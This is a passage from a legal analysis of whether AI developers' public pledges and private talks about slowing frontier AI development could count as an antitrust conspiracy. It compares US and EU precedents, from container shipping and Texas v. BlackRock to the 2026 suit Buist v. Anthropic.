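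A developer that announced a long pause would look more like the chicken producers than the tire makers. A conditional pledge avoids the danger of going first, since the developer stops only if the others do. But it also assures rivals that the developer will stop if they do, and going first is dangerous without that kind of assurance.

The buyers had also cited the European inspections as a plus factor. Lioi gave them no weight because the investigation was at an early stage, concerned only tires sold in Europe, and was conducted under a law that prohibits some conduct the Sherman Act allows. By the same reasoning, a European investigation of the AI developers would give American plaintiffs little help unless it turned up evidence they could use.

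Judge Lioi had allowed the buyers to ask to amend their complaints, and they sought to add allegations from the European investigation. The tire makers opposed this, as Perlman (2025) reported in *Tire Cos. Resist Bid To Add EU Probe Info to Price-Hike Suit*. Lioi refused the request on March 31, 2026. The conduct in the new complaints was still "more likely explained by, lawful, independent action", according to MLex's *Purchasers denied another chance in US tire price-fixing case* (2026). She dismissed the cases with prejudice, according to WSGR, the law firm that represented Continental. The buyers therefore could not refile the claims, and only an appeal could revive them.

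### Michelin's challenge in Luxembourg

Michelin asked the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, to annul the Commission's decision to inspect it. The case revealed that the Commission had screened "hundreds of thousands" of earnings calls for signs of coordination, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Court Judgment Reveals the Extent of European Commission Market Surveillance*.

In July 2025 the court held that statements on earnings calls could be serious enough evidence to justify an inspection, according to the law firm Ashurst's *General Court*. Michelin won only on the period before January 16, 2019. The court annulled that part of the decision because the Commission had too little evidence for it, according to European Rubber Journal's *Michelin welcomes EU court ruling in antitrust case* (2025). The Commission also cannot use documents about that period that it seized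 in the inspection. Michelin chose not to appeal, MLex reported. The investigation continued after the judgment, and the Commission has not so far found that the tire makers broke the law.

The General Court decided whether the Commission had enough evidence to look for more, while Lioi decided whether the buyers had described a plausible conspiracy. Neither court decided whether the companies had colluded, so their rulings do not conflict on that point. The Commission could search the companies' offices before accusing them of anything, but private plaintiffs in the United States have to pass the *Twombly* test before they can demand documents.

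What the Commission looks for may be the part of the European case most relevant to AI developers. According to Freshfields' *No Safe Harbour*, signaling can include a statement about "how a company might respond to competitors' behavior", and a pledge to pause if others do is a statement of that kind.

### How a concerted practice differs from an agreement

European law, like American law, permits conscious parallelism. A company may watch its competitors and adapt to what they do or what it expects them to do. But it must decide its own policy independently, and it may not have direct or indirect contact with competitors if the purpose or effect is to influence their conduct or reveal its own plans. The European Commission set out these rules in *Case AT.39850 Container Shipping* (2016). The Commission does not have to show that anyone promised anything, since a company's "declaration of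 intention" can be enough if it substantially reduces competitors' uncertainty about what the company will do.

A concerted practice has three parts: contact between competitors, later conduct on the market, and a causal link between the two. The link is the hardest to prove, so the EU's courts presume it. If a company took part in the contact and stayed in business, they assume it used what it learned unless it proves otherwise. *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009) concerned five Dutch mobile operators that had discussed cutting their dealers' commissions. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that a single meeting could be enough for the presumption to apply.

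Suppose the owner of one gas station calls the owner of the other on Sunday night and says that she will charge $3.70 from Monday. The second owner promises nothing, but on Monday she charges $3.70 too. In an American court, the customers would have to persuade a jury that the two had agreed, and the second owner would stress that she had promised nothing. In Europe, that defense would not help much. Because she heard a competitor's plan and went on selling gas, she would have to prove that the call had not affected her price.

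She could protect herself by telling the first owner at once that she did not want such information, or by reporting the call to the authorities. Lawyers call this public distancing. The Court of Justice recognized another defense in *Eturas* (2016), a case about an online booking system that many Lithuanian travel agencies used. The system's administrator had sent the agencies a message saying it would cap their discounts at 3 percent. The court held that sending the message did not prove that an agency had read it. An agency that knew of the message could be liable even if it had said nothing, but it could rebut the presumption of collusion by objecting, reporting the message or showing that it had regularly given larger discounts.

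These rules fit private disclosures better than public ones. A developer cannot refuse to receive an essay that the whole industry is reading, and it would be odd to require every company to denounce its rivals' published opinions. The Commission has therefore treated genuinely public announcements more leniently, although its case against container shipping carriers shows that this leniency has limits.

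### The carriers' announcements

From 2009 to 2015, fourteen container shipping companies regularly announced what the industry calls general rate increases. Each announcement included a route, a starting date and an amount in dollars per standard container. One carrier announced first, three to five weeks before the starting date, and the others followed with similar figures. In the autumn of 2012, for example, OOCL and UASC announced increases for the route from Asia to Europe on September 26, and the other twelve carriers had followed by October 25. All fourteen set November 1 as the starting date, and the increases were between $500 and $550.

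The Commission counted 7 to 12 such rounds a year on this route. It found no announced price cuts in the whole period, although prices were often falling.

The announcements were of little use to customers. A shipper who read that a rate would go up by $500 still did not know the total price and could not compare carriers. The shipper also could not rely on the increase, because the carriers sometimes postponed or changed it after seeing what the others had announced. The Commission was concerned that a carrier could use an announcement to test whether its rivals would support an increase before it risked losing customers. U.S. airlines had gained the same advantage from first ticket dates.

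One customer told the Commission that the carriers must have made an underlying agreement on price changes, but the Commission said it had found no evidence of one. Without such evidence, an American plaintiff would have had to infer an agreement from the announcements themselves. The Commission could instead proceed on the theory that the announcements and the replies to them were a concerted practice.

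The carriers denied breaking the law but offered to change their announcements, and in July 2016 the Commission made the changes binding for three years, from December 2016. They promised to do the following:

- stop announcing increases as a bare amount or percentage;
- include the base rate and the main surcharges, about 90 percent of the full price, if they chose to announce prices at all;
- announce prices no more than 31 days before they took effect;
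- treat an announced price as a maximum, which they could undercut but not exceed.

The carriers could still negotiate privately with individual customers and publish ordinary financial reports. The text Hamburg Süd signed, for example, exempted general information about its finances.

The Commission wanted announcements that customers could use and rely on. That remedy would be hard to apply to a slowdown in AI development, because a binding limit on development mainly reassures the developer's rivals, while a binding maximum price protects customers and leaves carriers free to compete below it.

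### Wood pulp and the guidelines of 2023

The carriers settled, so no court decided whether their announcements were unlawful. They would have had a respectable defense in *Wood Pulp* (1993), in which the Court of Justice overturned most of a Commission decision against several dozen producers. The producers had announced their prices to customers before each quarter, often at nearly the same time and at the same level.

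The court held that parallel conduct proves a concerted practice only if coordination is "the only plausible explanation" for it. Court-appointed experts found another explanation. Pulp made up 50 to 75 percent of the cost of paper, so paper makers had asked for early notice of pulp prices to plan their own. News traveled quickly because buyers talked to several sellers, some agents worked for more than one producer and the trade press reported the prices. Producers in such a market could match each other within days without secret contact. The court also found that announcing prices to customers did not in itself reduce the producers' uncertainty about what their rivals would do next.

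Monckton Chambers' *Commission accepts commitments regarding container freight announcements* (2016) called the container case a significant departure from *Wood Pulp*. The facts also differed, since paper makers had asked for the pulp prices, while shippers got only part of a price that might never take effect. The *Wood Pulp* test is less useful to a company if the Commission has documents showing contact between competitors, because the Commission is then no longer relying on parallel conduct alone.

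The Commission's current guidelines on cooperation between competitors, adopted in 2023, keep the general rule it had applied to the carriers. A unilateral announcement that is genuinely public, for example in a newspaper, is usually not a concerted practice. The Commission made an exception for when competitors respond with their own announcements, since they may be working out the terms of coordination in public. A lone statement is therefore fairly safe, but the company making it cannot control whether rivals respond in this way.

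### A California pledge read in Brussels

EU competition law can apply to Anthropic's pledge even though the company made it in California. The law covers coordination that companies carry out in the EU or that will foreseeably have immediate and substantial effects there. The developers sell their models to Europeans, who would also have to wait for better ones during a pause. The Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual revenue. Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, bans concerted practices under its own Competition Act.

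Anthropic's statement of June 2026 was public and at first drew no matching pledge, so it would probably fall under the general rule. The exchange in September is harder to defend, because Amodei proposed coordination and the heads of rival companies replied within hours.

| | Wood pulp | Container shipping | AI developers, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they announced | Prices for the next quarter | An increase, a route and a date | Support for slowing down, without a rate or date |
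| How rivals responded | Similar prices | Similar increases, usually within weeks | Public support within hours |
| Who else could use it | Paper makers | Hardly anyone | Legislators, employees and customers |

The September exchange resembles the shipping rounds in its sequence but not in its content. In the container case, the Commission quoted a judgment about exchanges that remove uncertainty over the "timing, extent and details" of what competitors will do, and Altman's and Musk's posts removed hardly any of that uncertainty. If the developers began to publish dates or limits on training and adjusted them to match each other, their conduct would be much closer to the carriers'.

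The private talks about safety between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could be a greater risk. Suppose an employee mentioned in one of these talks that their company's next model would be three months late. An American plaintiff would still have to show that the companies had agreed on something, but the European Commission could presume that the other companies had taken the delay into account, unless they had objected, had reported the disclosure or could show that they had kept to their own schedules.

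European law is also clearer than American law about whether a research slowdown restricts competition. Article 101 expressly covers agreements and concerted practices that limit or control "technical development". In 2021 the Commission applied this to Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which had technology that could clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. They had agreed on the size of the cleaning-fluid tanks and how far a car should travel between refills, and had assured each other that none would compete by cleaning more thoroughly. BMW and Volkswagen paid a total of €875 million, but Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the arrangement. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal of American suits over the carmakers' cooperation.

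The Commission told the carmakers that some of their cooperation was acceptable, such as standardizing the opening through which drivers add the fluid and discussing the fluid's quality. AI developers could similarly distinguish sharing safety methods from limiting how good their models become. Their case would still differ, because the carmakers had held back a technology that protected the public, while the developers would say that the technology they were holding back endangered it.

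### No waiver to request

Companies that wanted to cooperate in Europe could once notify the Commission and ask for an individual exemption. The EU abolished that system in 2004, and companies must now judge for themselves whether an agreement is lawful. A restriction of competition is allowed if it meets four conditions:

1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
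2. Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
3. The restriction is indispensable to achieving it.
4. Competition remains possible in a substantial part of the market.

Developers who agreed to slow down would have trouble meeting at least three of these conditions. They would have to explain how slower development promotes technical progress, perhaps by arguing that a safer model is a better product. They would also have to show that individual delays, shared safety research or legislation could not have achieved the same result. If every leading developer joined, little competition to improve the best models might remain. The second condition looks easier to meet, because the people who use AI would also benefit from avoiding a catastrophe, but the developers would have to estimate that benefit, which nobody can measure well.

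The developers can raise this defense, at least in principle, whereas an American court that applied the per se rule would not consider it. But if they judged wrongly, they would find out only when the Commission or a court disagreed. Constantin pointed out that Europe therefore has no equivalent of the waiver Amodei requested in Washington, and that the Commission's only soft safe harbor for standards set by competitors covers sustainability. The Commission can still give informal guidance on new questions, but that guidance does not bind the courts.

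Developers may need less coordination in Europe if the law already requires what they want to agree on. Constantin (2026) observed in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that much of Amodei's proposal had become law in Europe in August 2025. A company that delays a model to meet a legal requirement has a reason to do so that doesn't depend on its rivals.

European officials have shown interest in restraining AI but not in letting developers organize the restraint. In September 2026, Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* questioned whether the EU could act on Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's pledge to curtail AI. The EU's top antitrust enforcer called for regulation of AI companies and argued that competition among them reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. A senior American official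 was more open to the developers' plans, saying enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether these were a problem.

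## Texas v. BlackRock: pledges made for a public purpose

In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, three of the world's largest asset managers. The states alleged that the three firms had agreed to use their shares in coal companies to reduce coal production, and cited the firms' public climate pledges as evidence. The asset managers, like the AI developers, said they wanted to prevent a public danger, whereas Valassis and U-Haul had offered to compete less so that they could charge more.

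### The pledges

Thirteen states were plaintiffs in the case by January 2025. Their amended complaint concerned nine publicly traded coal companies, and the three asset managers together owned 25 to 34 percent of seven of them. Judge Jeremy Kernodle of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas described the pledges in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (2025).

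BlackRock and State Street joined Climate Action 100+, a group of investors, in 2020. Its members pledge to press companies to cut greenhouse gas emissions in line with the Paris climate agreement, make their boards answerable for climate risks and disclose more about those risks. BlackRock and Vanguard joined the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative on the same day in 2021, and State Street joined a few weeks later. The initiative's members promise to use their votes and their meetings with companies to help bring the emissions of everything they invest in to net zero by 2050 or sooner.

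Neither pledge set a limit on coal, but the states argued that each implied one, because a coal company cannot realistically cut its emissions except by producing less. They also quoted more explicit documents. The organizations behind the Net Zero initiative expected members to stop supporting coal companies that were expanding, and Climate Action 100+ wrote in 2023 that reaching net zero means "coal production declines towards zero".

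The three companies had repeated these goals in their own names. State Street said that a company's environmental, social and governance (ESG) score would soon be as important as its credit rating. Vanguard wrote that meeting the Paris targets would require companies to produce less thermal coal, the kind that power stations burn. BlackRock and State Street then voted against directors of coal companies that disclosed too little about climate risk, and Vanguard talked with the managers of at least four of the coal companies.

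According to the states, the price of thermal coal rose by 25.5 percent between 2019 and 2022 while the publicly traded companies' output fell by 19.2 percent. In the southern Powder River Basin, a major coal region, publicly traded companies cut output by 18.2 percent but privately held ones raised it by 6.1 percent.

### The government's brief

In May 2025 the Justice Department and the FTC filed a statement of interest, a brief that gives the government's view of a case it is not a party to. The Justice Department said it was the agencies' first formal statement in federal court on how antitrust law applies to investors that own shares in competing companies.

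The agencies argued that courts had long condemned "concerted efforts to reduce output" and that environmental aims were no defense, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *FTC and DOJ support Republican state attorneys general*. They also argued that an investor can violate Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the merger statute, without controlling a company, as long as its stake is large enough to influence the company not to compete. But they accepted that asset managers may discuss good governance with directors.

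The brief was not politically neutral. The agencies cited President Trump's declaration of an energy emergency and an order calling for more coal production. Their legal argument would apply equally to a goal the president favored, but the government can choose which cases to support.

### What the asset managers answered

The three companies called the claims "half-baked and untested" and said the states had no example of any of them telling a coal company to produce less, according to Reuters' *BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street ask court to dismiss US antitrust lawsuit*. They had an answer to each part of the evidence:

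| What the states cited | The asset managers' answer |
|---|---|
| Membership of the climate groups | The groups resembled ordinary trade associations, and each company had said it would keep acting independently for its clients |
| The statement that coal production would decline towards zero | Climate Action 100+ wrote it, and the companies had not joined in it |
| Similar conduct by all three | They mostly joined and left the groups at different times, and Vanguard never joined Climate Action 100+ |
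| Votes against directors | The votes differed from one director to another, and the states did not accuse Vanguard of casting any |
| Falling output | Coal had been declining for decades, and output rose after 2020 |

The pledges had purposes besides cutting emissions. Even an investor who doesn't want less coal may want to know how a coal company plans to survive stricter climate rules. Vanguard had also said that disclosure helps the market price shares accurately. These purposes are a good defense of the votes on disclosure but a weaker defense of Vanguard's statement that companies would have to produce less coal, though describing what a target requires is different from telling a company to meet it.

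### What the judge inferred from joining

On August 1, 2025, Kernodle let all the federal antitrust claims proceed. But he agreed with the asset managers that signing the pledges was not direct evidence of an agreement. By signing, he wrote, a company announces a commitment to the public, but "not necessarily a commitment by Defendants to each other". Even the states did not contend that every signatory had joined the conspiracy.

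The states therefore needed circumstantial evidence, and Kernodle called the result "a close call". He found parallel conduct, although some companies had done more than others, because all three had joined a group whose goals would naturally reduce coal output, publicly confirmed those goals and then voted or lobbied for them. He also rejected the comparison with trade associations because the climate groups asked members for commitments, though he did not suggest that anyone made an illegal agreement in the groups.

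Kernodle then identified three plus factors:

- The companies shared a moral motive, since all had committed themselves to fighting climate change.
- They had an economic motive, because they owned billions of dollars' worth of coal shares that would gain from higher prices. Each was also more likely to influence the coal companies if the others helped.
- They had allegedly agreed to press coal companies to disclose future output, which would let those companies see each other's plans.

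The disclosure allegation is the most useful to the states, because coal companies could have used the information to coordinate. The moral motive is much weaker evidence. Judge Bea had given little weight to a common motive in the guitar case, and a shared belief may also explain the parallel conduct by itself. Two companies that believe coal is dangerous may join the same climate group without ever communicating with each other.

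The second part of the economic motive is easier to defend, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose each of the three asset managers owns 10 percent of a coal company, and holders of 80 percent of the shares vote. Defeating a director then takes just over 40 percent of all shares. A manager acting alone needs support from other shareholders with more than 30 percent, while the three together need others with just over 10 percent. Each manager therefore has a reason to want the others' help, but this does not prove that any of them asked for it.

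The asset managers also invoked an exemption in Section 7 for investors that buy shares solely as an investment. Kernodle answered that investors lose the exemption if they use the shares to reduce competition. He thought it plausible that the asset managers "did what they publicly said they were going to do".

A similar inference against AI developers would require more than the posts of September 12, 2026. The asset managers had joined organizations with written commitments and then cast votes. Developers would come closer to that conduct if they signed a common pledge on pacing, publicized it and then delayed their models. The July petition was also a common text, but its signatories asked the government to act.

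In one respect, the developers would be worse off than the asset managers. Kernodle applied the rule of reason because the alleged agreement was among investors to pressure companies in another industry, and courts had no experience with such an arrangement. He added that an agreement among competitors to reduce output in their own industry is illegal per se. Developers who agreed to limit their own output would be in the position of the coal companies.

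His opinion does not bind the California court hearing the case against the developers. Columbia Law School's *Climate Skeptics Rush to Misuse Texas v. BlackRock* (2025) also emphasized that he had to assume the states' allegations were true and that he left what he called "weighty economics questions" for later. One of those questions is why coal output fell. Broader economic and logistical forces appear to have held back production, according to S&P Global (2025).

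### The settlement and the remaining defendants

Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million and denied breaking the law. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*, Vanguard promised that for the next five years it would not urge any company in its American funds to take a particular step to reduce carbon emissions, or threaten to sell shares to influence a company. It also promised to stay out of organizations that require members to commit to climate goals during that period.

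Vanguard thus gave up some conduct that would be lawful for a company acting alone. The Sherman Act does not stop an investor from deciding by itself to ask a coal company for lower emissions. Vanguard accepted these limits to end the case, and no court has held that the law requires them. Vanguard also agreed to hand over certain evidence, which the states may be able to use against the other two companies.

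State Street said the suit remained "baseless and without merit", according to Insurance Journal's *Vanguard Settles Collusion Suit for $29.5 Million* (2026). In March, State Street and BlackRock asked the judge to narrow the case, arguing that electricity buyers were too far removed from the coal market to recover damages. The states replied in April that only Iowa and Nebraska were seeking damages for indirect buyers, according to MLex's *State plaintiffs oppose judgment in US ESG antitrust litigation* (2026). The companies filed another brief in May.

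Texas may also change its position. Ken Paxton, the attorney general who brought the suit, is leaving office and has been dropping some of his other cases. His elected successor, Nathan Johnson, plans to review all of Paxton's lawsuits and has signaled that he will not continue some of the more controversial ones (Klibanoff, Runnels and colleagues, 2026, *Paxton dropping suits as he prepares to leave office*). If Texas withdrew, the other states could continue without it.

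### Why a good purpose is no excuse

Kernodle wrote that "even well-intentioned moral motives are no excuse for antitrust violations". The Supreme Court explained this rule most fully in *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred members from discussing fees with a prospective client until the client had chosen an engineer, so clients could not compare prices. The society defended this ban on competitive bidding on safety grounds.

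Justice Stevens, writing for the Court, accepted that competition may lead some sellers to offer defective goods. But he held that Congress had decided competition is good for the public when it passed the Sherman Act, so courts could not reopen the question.

He also worried about how far an exception for dangerous products would extend. Cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all kill people if they are badly made, so such an exception would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". Sellers who believe that competition makes their industry unsafe can ask legislators for safety rules or an exemption.

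The society's argument closely resembled the one AI developers make about racing. Felstead suggests that courts might be more lenient when a disaster would hurt outsiders, but that does not separate the two cases, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who did not hire the designer. The scale of the danger is a better distinction, but Stevens's rule did not depend on how many people might die.

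He did leave room for professional rules that help competition. For example, the society could have proposed a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. AI developers might similarly defend a common standard for reporting safety tests, because customers could use the reports to compare models. A rule about how quickly a model may improve would be harder to defend.

The Court also upheld an order that stopped the society from publishing any official statement that competitive bidding was unethical. The society objected that the order violated its freedom of speech, but Stevens answered that a court may restrict some speech to undo an illegal agreement. The First Amendment would therefore give a developer's published views less protection after a court had found that the developer had conspired.

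### Motive as evidence of independence

A motive that does not excuse an agreement can still help show that there was no agreement. Suppose the owners of two competing gas stations both close on Sundays for religious reasons. If they agreed to close, their religion is no defense, because they agreed to limit output. But if there is no evidence of an agreement, their religion matters a great deal. An owner who closed on Sundays for years while the station across the road stayed open clearly did not need her rival's cooperation.

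*Professional Engineers* does not prevent a company from using motive in this second way. The engineers had a written rule, so their agreement was not in dispute. In a case like *Twombly*, the main dispute is whether an agreement existed, and a company may point to any reason that would have led it to act alone, whether profit, fear of liability or conscience.

The motive helps a company more if it gives the company a reason to act alone. If a developer finds that its new model can break into banks, it has a reason to delay that model even if every rival releases its own. If it believes the whole industry is moving too fast, delaying alone may achieve little, and the belief gives it a reason to seek an agreement. An executive may sincerely hold both beliefs. The first is good evidence of independent action, but a plaintiff could use the second as Kernodle used the asset managers' concern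 about the climate.

A company's concern is also more convincing if the company has already lost sales because of it. After Kernodle's ruling, the law firm Morgan Lewis advised companies with public environmental commitments to make sure their statements accurately reflected their own unilateral strategy (*Antitrust Scrutiny of ESG Initiatives by State Attorneys General Heats Up*, 2025). Such statements help only if they are true, because plaintiffs can compare them with internal messages obtained in discovery.

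### Four carmakers and California

In July 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen negotiated an agreement with California to cut their new cars' greenhouse gas emissions by an average of 3.7 percent a year through the 2026 model year. At the time, the Trump administration was planning to freeze the federal standards at their 2020 level. In August the Justice Department's Antitrust Division opened an inquiry into whether the four companies had illegally agreed with each other.

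The division closed the inquiry in February 2020 without taking action. John Elias, a career lawyer there, later told Congress that its political leaders had ordered the inquiry the day after the president attacked the deal on Twitter. Because of that allegation, and because no court examined the deal, the outcome is weak evidence of what the law allows. But the facts show how a state's involvement can make an agreement among competitors less likely, and easier to defend if there is one.

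A carmaker that signed with California would benefit even if no other company did, because it would know what the state expected of its cars for several years. The terms came from a regulator, so the carmakers did not need to work them out among themselves. They were in a similar position to the guitar makers, who had each responded to the same powerful retailer. The asset managers, by contrast, had joined private groups in which no public official set the terms or supervised the members.

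State involvement can also protect companies legally. Companies may lawfully negotiate with a government over the rules it will apply to them. Federal antitrust law does not forbid restraints that a state itself imposes, under a doctrine that dates from *Parker v. Brown* (1943). Private companies can rely on this doctrine only if the state has clearly adopted a policy of restricting competition and actively supervises what they do. The carmakers' deal fits these conditions less well than a regulation would, because each carmaker was free to refuse it.

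None of this would have protected a separate agreement among the carmakers, such as a pact to reject anything stricter than 3.7 percent. The same distinction could apply to AI developers if a state offered them terms for slowing down. Each could decide alone whether to sign, but a clause making its signature depend on its rivals' signatures would raise the same problem as a conditional pledge.

Informal encouragement from federal officials would not be enough to confer antitrust immunity. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies that had bought up surplus gasoline to support prices argued that federal officials had known about and approved of the program. The Supreme Court held that this gave the companies no immunity, because Congress had not authorized the officials to grant it.

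## Buist v. Anthropic: the lawsuit over the 2026 pledges

On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei called on developers to slow down together, four AI chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California. In *Buist v. Anthropic, PBC*, they allege that the four companies agreed to improve their competing models more slowly. The plaintiffs rely on an essay, some short replies to it and a series of private talks whose subject they do not know, whereas the asset managers in the coal case had joined groups with written commitments and then voted their shares.

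### The claim and its concessions

The plaintiffs are AI users in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They want to represent a nationwide class of people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They bring a single claim, under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, and ask for triple damages and an injunction (Levine 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). They did not add a claim under California's Cartwright Act, so they cannot invoke the state's new, more lenient rule on complaints.

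By October 3 all four companies had received the complaint, but none had responded. OpenAI's response was due on October 14 and the others' on October 15. Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins is to hold the first case conference on December 23. A magistrate judge can decide a civil case only if every party consents, so a different judge may rule on any motion to dismiss.

The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down alone. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported that they also do not object if the companies ask Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption. Stan noted that they do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. They object that the companies took a "shortcut" and replaced "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". Their lead attorney,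 Nick Rowley, presents the suit as a safety measure. He told Huamani that AI "could kill us all" if "private self-serving agreements" among profit-seeking companies control its safety.

Accepting that the fears are sincere makes the complaint more believable, but it also means conceding that each company may have had its own reason to slow down. Such a reason would not excuse an agreement, but it would make an agreement harder to infer.

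### Offer, acceptance and confirmation

The *Buist* plaintiffs argue that the defendants' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", whereas plaintiffs in a conspiracy case usually have to guess what the defendants told one another in private. Stan found no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes in the complaint. Every fact in it comes from a press report or a named executive's public statement.

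| Part of the theory | What the plaintiffs cite | What they do not have |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | Amodei's call for coordinated "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress" | A specific limit |
| Acceptance | Musk's and Altman's posts, and Hassabis's reply that the essay was the right path forward | A promise by any of them to slow down |
| Confirmation | Lehane's remark about several weeks of joint work | A record of what the companies discussed |
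| Knowledge of the legal risk | Amodei's request for a waiver and Altman's decision not to wait for one | Proof that both meant the same conduct |

The plaintiffs would not need plus factors if the posts were direct evidence of an agreement, but the Ninth Circuit held in *In re Citric Acid Litigation* (1999) that direct evidence must be explicit and require no inferences. A signed pact to delay new models would meet that standard, but Musk's post "Dario is right" does not, because a reader has to infer both that he was speaking for SpaceXAI and that the company would slow down if the others did.

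The plaintiffs therefore probably need circumstantial evidence too, and it must meet the *Twombly* standard. They can answer most of the *Kendall* questions better than the salon owner and the other merchants could, because they know who spoke, to whom, where and when, but they have more trouble answering "did what?"

### Agreeing with a plan or with an opinion

Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei "that we need to pace the frontier". In ordinary English, agreeing that something is true is different from agreeing to do something. Two neighbors may agree that people drive too fast on their street without either promising to slow down.

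The plaintiffs can answer that Amodei had done more than state an opinion. He had published a three-step plan that only a handful of companies could carry out, and Altman committed OpenAI to the first step in the same reply. If a company adopts the first step of a rival's plan and praises the rest, the rival may well start to count on it to follow the other steps too. In *Interstate Circuit*, the Supreme Court held that film distributors had joined a plan by taking part in it, even though they never wrote "I agree" to each other.

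But Anthropic had promised to take the first step, admitting outside evaluators, on its own, so OpenAI could copy it without joining an agreement. The companies will probably also cite Judge Kernodle's view that a public pledge is not necessarily a promise to the other signatories. He was writing about asset managers who, unlike the AI companies, had signed the same documents.

Two days after the first exchange, according to the complaint, Altman said that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be". This is the plaintiffs' best quotation, because it concerns speed and not only safety. They argue that consumers suffer when rivals agree that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce". But Altman's words describe a pace slower than is technically possible, while an antitrust court would ask whether the pace is slower than it would be under competition.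 A company that spends a month testing a finished model moves more slowly than it could, yet a competitive market might produce the same delay if customers want models that work safely.

Hassabis instead tied his support to the standards body he had proposed in July, which the federal government would oversee. In contract terms, his reply looks more like a counteroffer than an acceptance.

Musk's post is the weakest of the replies, and the complaint contains little else against SpaceXAI. The executives who signed the July petition came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to the complaint. Those are also the companies that Lehane said were working together. A judge examines the allegations against each defendant separately, as Judge Garcia did when he dismissed the Sherman Act claim against one shale producer and kept the others in the case.

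### Could a company have broken the agreement?

An informal agreement can still violate Section 1. The oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum* had no contractual duty to buy surplus gasoline and relied on what the Supreme Court called "an informal gentlemen's agreement". But a committee surveyed the surplus and recommended how much each company should buy, so the companies could tell whether one of them had failed to buy its share.

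If Google had released a far more capable model on September 20, Anthropic could hardly have complained that Google had broken its word, because nobody had named a date, a ceiling on capabilities or a minimum period of testing. Google could have said that it had taken all the time the model needed. If OpenAI had refused to admit any outside evaluators, it would plainly have broken a promise, but that promise did not limit what OpenAI could develop.

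The public statements were thus fairly definite about monitoring and vague about restraint, and they set no penalty for defection.

The plaintiffs' best reply is that competitors can agree on a goal first and settle the details later. Even a vague understanding could have commercial value. If Anthropic's managers believed on September 13 that their three main rivals would slow down, they might have postponed an expensive training run without knowing the exact size of the slowdown. The plaintiffs can add that the companies had a group where they could work out the numbers.

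That argument would be persuasive if the companies had committed to reaching a limit. If they had only decided to discuss one, they were still negotiating, which is not enough for a Section 1 claim.

### Guilt or caution

Amodei had asked the government to mediate the developers' talks "or at least enable" them with a waiver. The plaintiffs answer that no such waiver exists, that Congress has passed no exemption and that no agency has compelled the companies to act. They treat the request as a sign that the companies knew of the antitrust risk.

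A company can be liable in a civil case under Section 1 without knowing that it is breaking the law. The waiver request therefore matters only as evidence of whether there was an agreement. By itself it is weak evidence, because asking for permission to do something is not an admission of having done it.

Lehane's remarks make the request look more suspicious, because the plaintiffs can argue that the conversations Amodei wanted the government to permit had already begun. The companies would reply that they had only compared safety methods, which needed no waiver, and were waiting for a waiver before discussing the pace of development.

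The plaintiffs cite Altman's refusal to wait as proof of intent, but his full sentence weakens their reading. He welcomed a federal framework of "consistent safety requirements" and said OpenAI need not wait for an exemption or legislation "to begin the work of providing this confidence". Giving the public confidence in safety may involve outside testing, security or published reports, none of which requires a joint slowdown. A judge may read the whole statement, as the trial judge in *Twombly* read the full newspaper articles about Qwest.

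OpenAI may also have asked for legal guidance. *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a commentary written by ChatGPT, cites a WIRED report that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether an industry-wide slowdown could violate antitrust law. Asking legislators looks much more like caution than what oil executives did in the 1970s, when they wrote privately about how to reduce supply "short of collusion", though it would also show that OpenAI was thinking about a slowdown by the whole industry and not just its own.

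### Evaluation methods or pace?

The plaintiffs allege that representatives of the companies have met regularly in a working group since July. Lehane's "several weeks" fits that date, since his briefing came seven weeks after the July 28 petition. If the companies reached an understanding about the pace of development in these meetings, that would be the real agreement, and their vague public posts would matter much less.

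The plaintiffs can point to the timing. The executives signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" in July, the month the working group allegedly began to meet, so the group's members may well have discussed pacing. The companies can answer that the signatories asked the government to support developing tools for pacing AI, and that engineers can work on such tools without deciding when anyone should use them. The guitar case also favors the companies, because Judge Bea did not infer a conspiracy from the manufacturers' attendance at the same meetings.

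Discussions of evaluation methods and discussions of pace can overlap:

- If the companies compared ways of testing whether a model can break into a computer network, they exchanged safety information and left each company free to release what it liked.
- If they told one another when their next models would be ready, they exchanged the kind of information that helps competitors coordinate, even if nobody promised a delay.
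- If they agreed that nobody would release a model that failed a common test, they set a safety standard and also limited output, because a model that fails must wait.

The third case is the hardest to classify. Courts usually judge product standards under the rule of reason, since customers often benefit from them. But the companies could use a test to slow development by making it harder to pass than safety required, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether they had done so.

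Even talks confined to safety may be unlawful. An article in ProMarket argued that Project Glasswing, an alliance whose partners share sensitive information and best practices, risks violating Section 1. The *Buist* plaintiffs, however, sued over an alleged slowdown, not an exchange of safety information, so they need facts that connect the meetings to a slowdown.

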